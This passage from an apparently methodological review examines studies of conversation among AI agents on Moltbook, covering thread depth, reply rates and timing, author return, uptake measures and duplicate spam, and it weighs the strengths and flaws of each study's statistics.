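| Re-entry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Author returns | no | yes | yes |
| Turn alternation | no comment is deep enough | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Pairs of agents that answered each other | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Depth distinguishes the ten direct comments from the two chains, but not the dialogue from the monologue. Branching and author return don't distinguish the two chains either, and re-entry is higher for the monologue than for the dialogue. (Eziz's definition of re-entry, used here, does not count writing the post as taking part, so P's first comment is never a re-entry.) Only turn alternation and the number of mutual pairs identify the dialogue. Depth should therefore always be reported with at least one of these two measures, especially on a site where some accounts post the same text hundreds of times. Even perfect alternation does not show that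 the replies are relevant.

### How flat the threads are

All the studies of Moltbook's first weeks found very flat threads. In Holtz's data, the mean comment depth is 1.07, and 93.5% of comments got no reply. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments answer the post directly and only 0.09% have depth 3 or more. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of 10.7 million comments, about 5.7% of which answer another comment.

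| Study | Dates in 2026 | Comments directly on the post | Flat threads | Deepest comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | about 93% | – | 5 |
| Eziz | 28 January – 4 February | 87% | about 62% | 5 |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 28 January – 5 February | 88.8% | – | 5 |
| Zhang, Chu and colleagues | 28 January – 17 February | 94.3% | – | – |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January – 9 March | – | 85.6% | 47 |
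| De Marzo and colleagues, threads of 25 to 99 comments | 27 January – 6 October | – | 13.2% | rarely above 7 |

In a flat thread, no comment replies to another. (Eziz's 62% follows from his mean maximum depth of 1.38, since almost no thread in his data goes beyond depth 2.) The share of flat threads ranges across studies from 13.2% to 85.6%, but most of the difference could come from thread length. A thread with one comment is always flat. If each later comment has an 8% chance of replying to another comment instead of the post, then 92% of threads with two comments are flat, as are 72% of threads with five, but only 14% of threads with 25. The typical thread in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues has just two commenters, while De Marzo and colleagues looked only at threads with at least 25 comments, so the same habits could produce both figures. The share of flat threads is therefore a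 poor way to compare two sites unless their threads are about equally long. The share of comments that reply to other comments is less sensitive to length.

Long threads on Moltbook are wide and shallow. De Marzo and colleagues found a median maximum depth of 3 among threads of 25 to 99 comments, and depth grows roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.1, so a thread with ten times as many comments would be only about a quarter deeper. They also report that direct comments grow in proportion to all comments, as on Reddit, and take this as a sign that agents thread their conversations much as people do. But proportional growth only means that the share of nested comments stays the same as threads get longer, whether that share is 5% or 65%.

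Moltbook compares much less favourably with Reddit on the share of comments that are nested. Zhang, Chu and colleagues matched five Moltbook communities with subreddits on similar subjects, such as philosophy. On average, 6.4% of the Moltbook comments are nested, against 66.3% on Reddit, and the gap is at least 43 percentage points in every pair. Most of the Reddit comments date from 2018 and 2019, when the subreddits were well established, but the gap stays large when the comparison uses only each subreddit's first six months. Moltbook's youth is therefore not the main reason for the gap.

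De Marzo and colleagues report that thread depths clustered around a single peak at launch but around two peaks over the full eight months. Some threads apparently became systematically deeper than others, so first-week figures do not reliably describe the site as it is now.

### Whether authors come back

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 519,297 threads with at least one comment and found that the post's author never commented in 91.4% of them. They estimate that authors on Reddit take part in 30–40% of their own threads. The 91.4% is a share of threads, so an agent that wrote a thousand posts and ignored the comments on all of them counts a thousand times. The share of agents that never return could be quite different.

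They also found that in 39.5% of threads, a single agent other than the thread's author wrote more than half of the comments. That figure includes threads whose only comment came from another agent. A stricter count covers "monologues", which are five or more comments by one agent in the same thread. Other agents wrote 58,747 of these and thread authors wrote 4,954, a ratio of 11.9 to 1.

This ratio adds little to the finding that authors are absent. Authors took part in only 44,653 threads, and they wrote five or more comments in about 11% of those. If each monologue by another agent was in a different thread, these monologues also occurred in about 11% of threads. The word "monologue" may also mislead, because an author that answers five commenters once each writes as many comments as an agent that replies to itself five times. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing which message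 each comment answered.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues used this information to calculate that 8% of replies were to the agent's own content. If most of these were agents commenting directly on their own posts, they hardly affect the nested discussion. But only 11.2% of comments in that dataset are nested, so if "replies" means all comments and most of the self-replies were nested, more than half of the apparent conversation below the top level could be agents replying to themselves.

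Zhang, Chu and colleagues measured how often commenters returned to a discussion after someone challenged them. They searched nested comments for phrases such as "source?" and "disagree", then checked whether the author of the challenged comment appeared anywhere in the discussion below. The author did so in 1.2% of cases on Moltbook, compared with 40.9% on Reddit. However, the search works badly on agents' prose. In a sample of the hits, GPT-5.4 classified 66% of those from Reddit as real challenges, but only 22% of those from Moltbook.

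The poor search probably matters less than feared, because Reddit users also come back when nobody has challenged them. Among replies at similar depths in the same Reddit threads, authors returned after 43.5% of challenges and 37.4% of other replies. On Moltbook both rates are close to zero. Most of the gap between the two sites therefore exists because agents hardly ever return after any reply, not because of how they take criticism.

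### First comments arrive quickly

Among posts that received comments, the median time to the first comment was 24 seconds in Holtz's data, 16 seconds in Zhang, Mei and colleagues' data and 55 seconds in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. Zerhoudi and colleagues call such times "incompatible with reading and composition". That would be true of a human, but a language model can read a post and comment on it in a few seconds.

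On a site with enough visitors, posts will get quick first comments even if every agent is slow and never returns to a thread. Suppose 1,000 agents each check the site once every four hours, at random times, and comment on the newest post. On average, one arrives every 14 seconds. The time to the first comment therefore mostly measures traffic and is weak evidence of interaction.

### Eziz's two-part method

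The time from a comment to a reply is more informative, but an average delay mixes the chance that a comment gets a reply with the speed of the replies that come. On one site, every comment might get a reply after a day, while on another, one comment in ten might get a reply within seconds and the rest none. Eziz separates the two.

The analysis covers every comment in the data but no posts. For each comment, T is the time until its first direct reply, and C is the time from the comment to the end of the data. A comment with no direct reply by then is "censored", meaning that it may have received one after the data ends.

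The first part of the method estimates the chance of an answer within some period h, such as five minutes:

p(h) = P(T ≤ h, given that C ≥ h or T ≤ h).

The condition excludes comments posted too late to be observed for the full period, unless they had already received an answer. Dropping only the unanswered late comments pushes the estimate up. On Moltbook, the estimated share of comments that got an answer is 9.42% within five minutes and 9.82% within an hour, while the share that got one at any time in the data is 9.60%. This bias can explain why the one-hour estimate is higher than the overall share. The bias is small here because almost all the answers came quickly, but it could be larger on a site where they take hours.

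The second part looks only at comments that did get an answer. Half of the answers came within 4.55 seconds and 90% within 50 seconds. About 98% came within five minutes. Multiplying the two parts gives back the overall chance of an answer within five minutes:

0.0961 × 0.9806 = 0.0942.

Here 0.0961 is the share of comments that ever get an answer, adjusted for the observation period, and 0.9806 is the share of answers that come within five minutes. Threads stay short because most comments never get an answer. Even if every answer were instantaneous, the chance that a comment gets one within five minutes would rise only from 9.42% to 9.61%.

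Eziz describes this pattern as low incidence and fast response, and the estimates support this for his sample. But the sample covers less time than its dates suggest. The archive has a 41.7-hour gap in its comments and only 2,856 comments from before the gap, so nearly all the comments come from 63.5 hours between 2 and 4 February. In the short period before the gap, about 1% of comments got a reply, and the median wait was over eight minutes.

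Nearly all of the fast answers also come from one part of the site. Eziz sorts communities into six groups by keywords in their names. The group he labels "social and casual", which includes the default community, accounts for about 97% of all answered comments. In the other five groups combined, only 1.9% of comments got an answer, and each group's median wait was between 29 and 104 seconds.

The timing is also suspiciously regular. A tenth of the answers came within 3.67 seconds and half within 4.55, so the delays for about 40% of them differ by less than one second. Agents with different owners, models and workloads are unlikely to have such similar response times. A few programs posting comments in quick succession seem a more likely source. Eziz's formula also counts replies from the comment's own author, so an account that replies to itself after four seconds is recorded as having received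 a fast answer.

The branching figures fit this explanation. A comment at depth 1 gets 0.153 replies on average, while a reply at depth 2 gets 0.008, about a nineteenth as many. If agents joined conversations at a steady rate, the two figures should be about equal. The usual sequence is a comment, one quick reply and then nothing. Recomputing both parts without self-replies, and with each account limited to a few comments, would show how much conversation remains.

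### The same measures on Reddit

Eziz applied the same estimators to 9,878 comments from six technical subreddits, including r/Python and r/MachineLearning, from 31 January to 4 February 2026.

| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that got an answer | 9.6% | 36.2% |
| Median wait for an answer | 4.55 seconds | 39 minutes |
| 90% of answers came within | 50 seconds | 9.4 hours |
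| Mean maximum depth of a thread | 1.38 | 2.17 |

People on Reddit answered comments more often than agents on Moltbook did, but far more slowly. The Reddit data cover only five days, and a tenth of the answers took more than nine hours. Some late comments were therefore probably answered after the data ended, so 36.2% is likely too low. Eziz also reports how long it takes for the tendency to answer a comment to fall by half, which is 0.7 minutes on Moltbook and 2.6 hours on Reddit. These half-lives come from a fitted curve that puts the median Moltbook answer at 40 seconds, when the observed median is 4.55 seconds, so the observed times in the table are better evidence.

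The two samples differ in subject, which could explain part of the gap, so Eziz matched 813 pairs of threads on broad topic, hour of posting and number of comments in the first half hour. The Moltbook threads were still shallower, by 1.19 levels on average. In the matched threads, only 22 of 1,841 Moltbook comments (about 1.2%) got a reply, against 36% on Reddit. The difference in reply rates is larger after matching, presumably because matching leaves out most of the default community, with its four-second replies.

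The difference in depth between matched threads is harder to interpret. Most Moltbook threads end within minutes, while Reddit threads grow for hours, so a Reddit thread will usually end up longer than a Moltbook thread with the same number of comments after half an hour. The matched Moltbook threads had 7.7 fewer comments on average, which left less room for depth. Matching on final length would test depth more fairly, but it wouldn't change the finding about unanswered comments, which is the stronger evidence that agents on Moltbook conversed less than people on Reddit.

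### Why the threads might be flat

The threads may look flat only because crawlers missed some of the nested comments, as happened to Zerhoudi and colleagues. A thread is counted as flat if the crawler misses its only nested comment, and an author that returned only to answer a commenter is counted as absent if the crawler misses that reply. Both of the study's figures, 85.6% and 91.4%, are therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

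But missing comments can't plausibly explain the whole gap with Reddit. For Moltbook's true share of nested comments to equal Reddit's 66.3%, crawlers would have had to lose about 96% of the nested comments while keeping all the direct ones. Zhang, Chu and colleagues also used the site's own depth field to confirm that comments without a link to another comment were direct replies. This rules out lost links, though not comments that the API never returned. The threads that De Marzo and colleagues analysed are small enough for a single request to return them whole, and they are still shallow. Moltbook reports a total comment count for each post, so anyone with a crawl can check for missing comments by comparing that total with the number stored.

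Scheduled runs are another possible explanation. With check-ins about four hours apart, as in early February, an agent might not be running when someone answers it. But a schedule alone would only delay replies. The main stretch of Eziz's data is long enough for about fifteen check-ins, and agents that answered at their next one would have produced many replies with waits of up to four hours. Fewer than 2% of the answers took more than five minutes. Eziz found at most a weak four-hour rhythm across the site, but agents on separate clocks would not produce a shared rhythm anyway. With each agent's check-in times, researchers could count how many check-ins it let pass after someone answered it.

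The median account in Price and colleagues' data was active for only two and a half minutes, so many agents may never have checked in again. Researchers should therefore calculate author return separately for agents that were still active on the site a day later. This needs no new data and could change the results considerably.

An agent that is still running may not return to a thread because it has no record of commenting there, which would explain why slow answers are nearly absent. A site can make such a record unnecessary by showing an agent the replies to its posts. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the heartbeat instructions did not include a step for checking these replies until about 1 March. In the four days after a new version made this step the first priority, post authors took part in 12.7% of threads, compared with 13.1% before. This is some evidence that agents needed more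 than a reminder, but four days is a short period, and the crawl missed some of the nested comments in which authors would have answered. Isolating the effect of memory would require giving a record of past threads to a random half of otherwise identical agents while leaving the instructions unchanged.

Feed ranking could have the same effect as forgetting if it pushes old threads out of an agent's view. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the first comment in a thread attracts the most replies 17.5% of the time. This exceeds chance, and so suggests that position matters, only if threads typically have six or more comments, and most have fewer than six commenters. A proper test of ranking needs a record of the feed as each agent saw it, or an experiment that randomly changes where threads appear.

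Zhang, Chu and colleagues tested the effect of visibility by giving four language models a claim. They varied whether the model could see another user's challenge to the claim and whether it was notified of a reply. GPT-5.4 used phrases of concession or clarification in 40.9% of its responses when it saw the challenge and in 7.8% when it did not. The rate was 7.3% when it saw a comment of the same length that did not challenge the claim, so the disagreement itself made the difference. Notification had a smaller effect and slightly lowered the rate for one model. The researchers conclude from these results that platform design accounts for much of the gap with Reddit.

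The experiment shows that models can respond to a challenge they are shown. But every run prompted the model for a response, so the experiment could not measure whether an agent would have returned to the thread on its own, which almost never happens on Moltbook. Moltbook's server logs could show whether agents return at all, because an agent has to request a thread before it can read it. If agents never requested their old threads, the cause lies in their memory, their instructions or the feed. If they did read the replies but didn't answer, the problem is how the models handle replies.

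## Whether a reply uses what it answers

Two agents can take turns for ten comments and still ignore what the other wrote. Researchers have to look at the text to check for uptake, which means that a reply uses the particular content of the message it answers.

The idea comes from classroom research. For *Measuring Conversational Uptake* (2021), Demszky, Liu and colleagues asked maths teachers and trained classroom observers to rate 2,246 exchanges between a pupil and a teacher. The raters gave a high uptake rating to an exchange in which a pupil explained a subtraction and the teacher asked, "Why did we take away 10?" They gave a low rating to one in which a pupil said that an obtuse angle is more than 90 degrees and the teacher told the class to put their pencils down and brainstorm. The team left out pupils' remarks of fewer than five words, since a bare "yes" gives the teacher little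 to take up.

Demszky and colleagues also count simple acknowledgement as uptake, and "You got it. That's a good thought" received a middling rating. That is reasonable for a teacher in a classroom, but language models produce polite acknowledgements so readily that almost every reply on a forum of them would count as uptake.

### Word overlap and embeddings

The simplest way to measure uptake is to count shared words. Let C be the set of different content words in a comment and P the set in the post, leaving out words like "the" and "of". Their Jaccard similarity is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

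J = |C ∩ P| / |C ∪ P|.

Suppose the comment has 10 content words, the post has 40, and they share 4. Together they contain 10 + 40 − 4 = 46 different words, so J = 4/46 = 0.087.

Some of this overlap may be accidental, since many agents on Moltbook write about memory, agents and humans whatever the post is about. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, therefore subtract the comment's average overlap with ten randomly chosen posts:

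specificity = J(comment, its own post) − average J(comment, random post).

If the random posts give an average of 0.012, the comment's specificity is 0.075. A comment with a specificity of zero or less fits its own post no better than it fits the random ones.

Jaccard similarity (J) is easy to misread because comments are usually much shorter than posts, which makes low values normal. In the example, 40% of the comment's words appear in the post, but J is below 0.09. Even if all ten words came from the post, J would be only 10/40, or 0.25.

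Counting shared words misses the link between a post about memory loss and a comment about forgetting. Comparing the texts' embeddings can catch it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The formula stays the same, except that the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings replaces J. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. However, two texts on the same subject will have similar embeddings even if neither responds to the other.

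### Telling real replies from random ones

Demszky and colleagues reasoned that if one can't tell a real reply from a random one, there is no uptake. They trained BERT, a small language model, on 259,000 exchanges, showing it three random replies for each real one. Let D(t, s) be the probability the model assigns to t being the real reply to s, and let T′ be a random reply. The score, a version of a statistical distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

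pJSD(t, s) = log 2 + ½ [log D(t, s) + E log(1 − D(T′, s))],

where E is the average over random replies. If the model can only guess, D is always 0.5 and the score is 0. If it gives the real reply 0.9 and the random ones 0.1, the score is 0.59, and the maximum is 0.69. (The paper prints a minus sign before the ½. That would give higher scores to replies that look random, so it is presumably a slip.)

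| Measure | Correlation with the raters' judgements |
|---|---|
| Share of the pupil's words that the teacher repeats | 0.523 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.450 |
| Embedding similarity (Sentence-BERT) | 0.390 |
| Trained classifier (pJSD) | 0.540 |

The simple count of repeated words did better than embeddings and almost as well as the trained classifier. It probably did better than Jaccard similarity because Jaccard scores fall when a teacher adds words of their own. None of the correlations is high, but the raters didn't agree closely either. On average, one rater's judgements correlated at 0.474 with those of the other two.

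The classifier scores answers and rephrasings higher than word counts do. But both methods failed when a pupil pointed out that the teacher had written a one instead of a two, and the teacher thanked the pupil for the correction. Anyone using the classifier on a forum would have to choose the random replies carefully. If they come from the whole site, the classifier can succeed by matching topics, without learning anything about uptake.

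### Interaction Theater

Shekkizhar and Earle merged three public Moltbook archives into a dataset of 800,730 posts and 3,530,443 comments, written by 22,651 agents from 27 January to 17 February 2026. They conclude that the agents produce "interaction theater", independent output that looks like a discussion.

Their main evidence is a sample of about 50,000 comments, each paired with its post. In 65% of pairs, the comment shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post, including 56% in which the two shared no content words at all. In the other 9%, the comment presumably shared a word or two with its post, but no more than it shared with random posts.

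Some of these comments were relevant anyway. Of those that shared no words with their post, 29% (16% of the whole sample) were still meaningfully closer to it in embedding than to random posts. About 40% of comments therefore had no link to their post by either measure, or up to 49% if none of the other 9% were related in meaning. This range is a fairer headline figure than 65%. It may still be too high, because half of all comments have 22 tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer, and a short question like "Which version?" can be a good response and share nothing with the post.

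Shekkizhar and Earle then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort 2,000 comments into six categories.

| Category | Share of the sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 28.0% | An offer to reveal how to get 10,000 followers |
| Off-topic | 22.2% | Thoughts on digital existence, under a post about roadmaps |
| Self-promotion | 16.7% | An invitation to the commenter's own community |
| Substantive | 13.2% | Doubts about fees and outages, under a post praising a payment network's speed |
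| On-topic | 11.5% | Little more than a restatement of the post's title |
| Generic affirmation | 8.2% | "Great insight! Everyone follow and upvote!" |

These shares don't represent Moltbook as a whole, because Shekkizhar and Earle chose 500 comments with high specificity, 1,000 with zero and 500 with negative specificity. Comments that already looked generic therefore made up three quarters of this sample, compared with 65% of the larger one. Reweighting would raise the share of substantive and on-topic comments from 25% to roughly 30%, so they would still be a minority.

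The judge's ratings agree fairly well with the word counts. The judge gave high-specificity comments an average of 3.29 out of 5 for responsiveness, compared with 1.38 for comments with zero specificity, and classified 42.6% of the high-specificity comments as substantive.

A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated 200 of the pairs and chose the same category in 66.5% of cases. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

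κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is 0.557, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. It implies that chance alone would produce agreement in about 24% of cases. Both judges come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

Shekkizhar and Earle also argue that most agents vary what they write, which makes the site look livelier than it is. They compress two comments by the same agent, separately and together, and compute

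NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the compressed length. The result is near 0 for identical texts and near 1 for texts with nothing in common. Among agents with at least ten comments, 67.5% averaged 0.8 or more. But Shekkizhar and Earle decided against using the same measure to compare comments with posts, because it gives nearly identical values for short texts whatever they contain. That problem applies equally to two short comments by one agent, so the 67.5% is weak evidence of variety.

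### Why later comments contain few new words

Agents that ignore each other might repeat what earlier commenters wrote. To measure this, Shekkizhar and Earle took 20,000 posts with at least five comments and calculated the share of each comment's words that had not appeared in any earlier comment on the post.

| Comment | Share of words that are new |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 82.2% |
| 5th | 63.2% |
| 10th | 44.7% |
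| 15th | 32.3% |
| 20th | 21.0% |
| 30th | 9.7% |

They infer that additional agents bring no new perspectives, only variations on what others have covered. The figures don't establish this, and they are even weaker evidence of whether the agents read one another.

The formula counts every word, including "the" and "agent", so later comments in any discussion will tend to add fewer new words. Most common words have appeared after twenty comments. Two people who disagree about a tax will also repeat the same words while making different points.

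Novelty can fall faster when agents respond to each other. An agent that quotes an earlier comment and answers it will repeat more words from the thread than one that ignores the thread and advertises a new cryptocurrency. Judging comments by novelty would therefore rank the advertisement above the reply.

The set of threads also changes along the curve, because only threads with at least thirty comments have a thirtieth comment. These long threads are also where a few accounts tend to post the same thing many times. One agent commented 1,002 times on a single post. An exact copy of an earlier comment adds no new words, so if half of the thirtieth comments were copies, the other half would have to average 19% new words to produce the observed 9.7%.

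Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had AI agents continue real Reddit discussions and measured how similar the comments in a discussion were to each other. The average similarity was 0.541 for ordinary agents, 0.458 for agents with personas based on real users, and 0.225 for the humans. The similarity of Moltbook's comments fell between that of the humans and that of the agents with personas. Each agent in the simulation received the earlier contributions as part of its input, so comments can be very repetitive even when agents are given what the others wrote.

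The same team also found that repetition can fall as interaction rises. In an experiment with 221 students, adding AI agents to a discussion cut the share of participants who got no reply from 63% to 27% or less. The average similarity between the students' own comments also fell, from 0.40 to about 0.30. Neither high nor low repetition is therefore a good guide to whether participants are interacting. A more informative test would be whether later comments reuse unusual words that an earlier comment introduced and the post doesn't contain.

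### Copied messages

Exact copies are much easier to interpret. If an agent leaves the same reply under a hundred posts, the reply can't depend on the content of each post, although the agent may still have chosen where to put it. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages in Moltbook's first days were exact duplicates.

The most common template began "we are drowning in text" and appeared 2,623 times. The second most common advertised a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke. Holtz writes that seven templates make up 16.1% of all messages, but the counts he lists add up to 9,639, or about 7.5%. Another of the seven, with 1,557 copies, began "this hits different. i've been thinking about this exact". A reader who saw it once might well take it for a thoughtful response, so it makes sense to search for duplicates before asking people or models to judge individual comments.

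Holtz also argues that agents copied templates word for word and rarely adapted them. After removing the duplicates, he compared random pairs of messages and found that only 0.20% had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5. But comparing random pairs is a poor way to find adapted copies. If 4.5% of the messages were variations on a single template, both messages in a random pair would come from that group only 0.20% of the time. His figure is thus compatible with thousands of adapted copies.

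Overlap figures from different studies are comparable only if each comes with its own random baseline. The average similarity between Holtz's random pairs was 0.041, while comments in Interaction Theater had an average similarity of 0.024 with the posts they were under. These figures don't show that comments resemble their own posts less than random messages resemble each other, because Holtz seems to have kept common words like "the" and the texts differ in length.

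### Comments that fit their posts better than chance

In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) is more favourable about Moltbook, concluding that its agents are "demonstrably reading what they are responding to". Ayan compared the embeddings of 50,000 comments with those of their posts and found an average similarity of 0.182, against 0.117 for random pairs.

This is compatible with Interaction Theater, which also found that comments are on average closer to their own posts than to random ones. If 35% of comments had a similarity of 0.30 and the rest were no closer than chance, the average would be 0.18. Both results could come from the same data, since one study reports the average and the other reports how many comments fall short.

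The studies also differ in which posts they include. Ayan found that 62.8% of posts in the site's first two months were transactional. Most of these were short strings of code for minting tokens, which means claiming units of a cryptocurrency. No one writes them to start a conversation, so Ayan excluded them from the comparison. Shekkizhar and Earle don't describe any such filter.

Token posts can't explain much of their 65%, however, because Ayan found 83.7% of comments under other posts. Even if every comment on a token post were generic, leaving those comments out would only lower the figure to about 58%. Token posts in the random baseline would instead make comments look more specific than they would against ordinary posts, because a comment shares almost no words with a string of code, which lowers the baseline.

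Spam could matter far more. According to Ayan, 0.16% of posts hold 52.8% of all comments, and a handful of bots wrote most of those comments. If the same was true of the Interaction Theater sample, and 95% of the comments in these threads were generic, then only 31% of comments in all other threads would need to be generic for the overall figure to be 65%. Sampling one comment per agent would show whether the result describes agents in general or just a few spammers.

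There is some evidence that generic comments are widespread. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify 62.3% of 2.8 million comments as having little substance, and report that they come from across the population, not only from the most active accounts. But the 62.3% includes 14.4% for which their program found no topic, and they did not check the detection against human judgement.

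Dube and colleagues suggest that the comments are generic because a post is a small part of what an agent reads. In one agent they inspected, instructions, tool descriptions and other fixed material took up about 25,300 tokens of input, so a 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of the total. That share doesn't measure the post's influence, since a ten-word question at the end of a long instruction file can determine what a chatbot writes.

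Ayan's claim about reading depends on a baseline of random pairs drawn from all ordinary posts on the site, so homophily alone could produce a difference. An agent that writes only about trading and comments only on trading posts will score above this baseline even if it reads none of them. Random posts from the same community would be a stricter comparison. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that Moltbook's communities are more uniform inside than Reddit's, but differ less from one another. A comment may therefore be just as close to another post in its community as to the one it answers. It is not yet known how much of Ayan's difference of 0.065 would remain under the stricter comparison, but the existing data could be used to find out.

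A different kind of baseline comes from *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), a study of language learners. The study recorded each learner speaking alone before a conversation to find which words the learner already used, then looked for words the learner adopted after the partner had introduced them. On a forum, an agent's earlier posts could serve as the baseline. If an agent has written about trading for weeks, the word "trading" in its reply is no evidence of uptake, but an unusual term that it first uses just after another agent did is fairly good evidence.

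### Replies to other comments

In Interaction Theater, only 5% of comments answer another comment, but these replies use more of what they answer than direct comments on posts do. Their average Jaccard similarity to the comment they answer is 0.095, compared with 0.024 between direct comments and posts. 27% of the replies share no content words with the comment they answer, while 56% of direct comments share none with the post.

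The difference in average similarity is partly due to length. The earlier example comment, with 10 content words, 4 of them shared, had a similarity of 0.087 under a post with 40 content words. As a reply to a comment with 10, its similarity would be 4/16, or 0.25. Length doesn't explain the second difference. Replies with no shared words should be more common when the message they answer is short, because it offers fewer words to repeat, but they are less common. This is better evidence that agents respond more closely when they answer a comment.

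Embeddings show a similar pattern. Dube and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.230 between direct comments and posts, but 0.477 between replies at depth 2 and the comments they answer. This fell slightly, to 0.433, at depth 3. Similarity to the original post rose with depth, from 0.230 for direct comments to 0.288 at depth 2 and 0.335 at depth 3. Dube and colleagues think this is more likely because only threads that stay on the subject get that deep than because agents focus more on the subject as they talk.

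Replies may also show more uptake because of who writes them. Shekkizhar and Earle point out that agents using the reply function may be more sophisticated than others. Agents that answer themselves would also raise measured uptake, since messages by the same author tend to share vocabulary. To separate these explanations, one could compare direct comments and replies by the same agents, leaving out replies to themselves.

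### Argument and disagreement

Zerhoudi and colleagues classified how each comment relates to the message it answers, which is more specific than looking for shared content. They used a language model that other researchers had trained on public debates and social media.

| Relation | Share |
|---|---|
| Inference: one message supports the other | 34.18% |
| Rephrase: the comment restates the message | 1.26% |
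| Conflict: the two disagree | 0.01% |
| No relation | 64.55% |

The classifier detects only arguments, so its results don't establish Zerhoudi and colleagues' claim that the last group has no connection in content to the post. Much ordinary conversation isn't argument. The teacher who asked "Why did we take away 10?" neither supported nor disputed what the pupil said, yet the raters counted the question as high uptake.

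The figure for conflict is hard to believe. It amounts to one disagreement in 10,000 pairs, or about 64 in the roughly 640,000 pairs that the team analysed by depth. Interaction Theater's example of a substantive comment disputes the post's claim about a payment network. Agents probably disagree less than people do, but they also tend to disagree politely, and a classifier trained on human debates may mistake "good point, though I'd add" for support. Finding out how many conflicts the classifier misses would require labelling a few hundred Moltbook comments by hand.

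Both "no relation" and rephrasing became more common further down in threads. The higher word overlap in replies could therefore come from agents restating comments rather than adding to them, since a restatement shares much of the original's vocabulary. But rephrasing is so rare overall that it probably accounts for little of the difference.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured word overlap between direct comments and posts, using Jaccard similarity, but their paper gives two different values for it. The section on population dynamics has 0.69% and the section on engagement has 3.2%, with no explanation of the difference. For a comment with 10 different words under a post with 100, 3.2% means that between three and four of the comment's words also appear in the post, while 0.69% means less than one. The paper describes both values as showing that comments have almost nothing to do with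 their posts, but 3.2% is compatible with a fair amount of shared vocabulary. The paper gives no random baseline for either value, so readers can't tell whether the overlap is greater than chance.

### How automatic measures fail

Usman and Williamson (2026) report three failures of this kind in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. The failures occurred in preliminary tests for an experiment on whether agents on simulated social media repeated a piece of misinformation they had seen.

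Usman and Williamson first used a keyword search, which found no matches even though some agents had closely paraphrased the claim. They then compared embeddings, which showed whether agents were discussing the subject but not whether they endorsed or rebutted the claim. Finally, they used two language models to label each agent's position. Only 43.6% of the labels matched (kappa = 0.258), and the two sets of labels differed on which way the treatment had moved the agents. Usman and Williamson decided not to rank the treatments on this evidence.

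How much each failure matters depends on the research question. Confusing rebuttal with endorsement matters little for detecting uptake, because both use the content of the message. It is a serious error when tracking how a false claim or a dangerous plan spreads through a population, because agents that reject the claim or plan would be counted as accepting it. Missed paraphrases are a problem in both cases because they make agents look less responsive than they are.

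The model judges in Interaction Theater agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.557, but sorting spam from substantive comments is easier than identifying an agent's position. Neither figure measures how often a judge sees a connection where none exists. Researchers could measure that by giving the judge some comments with the wrong post attached. If the judge rates 3% of these as responsive, a rate of 25% among the real pairs is good evidence that comments use the posts they answer, but if it rates 20% of them as responsive, most of that 25% could be false positives.

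## Whether agents change after contact

An agent can answer a message well without being changed by it. Suppose an agent that posts about trading reads an argument for keeping a diary of failed trades. It replies with a sensible objection, then goes back to posting what it would have posted anyway. The reply shows uptake, but the contact had no lasting effect. The agent would have changed if, the following week, it began to write about its own failed trades because of what it had read.

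Li and colleagues looked for lasting change of this sort in Moltbook posts from the launch to 8 February 2026. They converted each post into an embedding and tested individual agents for drift, feedback and contact. All three results were close to zero.

### Drift, feedback and contact

The drift test covers agents with at least ten posts. It splits each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half and averages the embeddings in each half, which gives two centroids. The agent's drift is

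D = 1 − cos(c_early, c_late).

Drift was mostly modest, and agents with more posts drifted less. Agents drifted in different directions, and they moved away from the average of all Moltbook posts as often as toward it.

Li and colleagues suggest that busy agents settle on a persona early, though they add that small samples may exaggerate the drift of the others. Sampling alone could produce the whole pattern. Take an agent that never changes, and let any two of its posts have a similarity of 0.3. With n posts in each half, the similarity of the two centroids is about

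0.3n / (1 + 0.3(n − 1)).

This agent would have a drift of 0.32 with ten posts in total and 0.04 with 100. A fair test would compare an agent's drift with the value from randomly splitting the same agent's posts, but the paper gives no such baseline.

The feedback test uses ten consecutive posts by one agent. The three with the highest vote scores have the centroid c_top, the three with the lowest have c_bot, and all ten have c_curr. The agent's next ten posts have the centroid c_next. With d as the cosine distance,

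Net Progress = [d(c_next, c_bot) − d(c_curr, c_bot)] − [d(c_next, c_top) − d(c_curr, c_top)].

If an agent's distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.35 to 0.40 and its distance from its popular ones falls from 0.35 to 0.30, its Net Progress is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Li and colleagues then shuffled the scores among the ten posts and recalculated Net Progress. The real and shuffled values were both centred on zero and overlapped almost completely. *MoltNet* reports, by contrast, that agents do respond to social rewards.

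The contact test starts from a comment. It takes the 20 posts the agent wrote before commenting on some post p, and the 20 it wrote afterwards. If S is the average similarity of a set of posts to p, then

Δ = S(20 posts after, p) − S(20 posts before, p).

A positive Δ means that the agent's posts moved closer to what it had commented on. As a baseline, Li and colleagues calculated Δ for random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on, to account for subjects that the whole site took up at once. Δ for the posts that agents had commented on was centred on zero and looked much like the baseline, and Li and colleagues call the interactions on Moltbook "socially hollow".

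### What these tests could have missed

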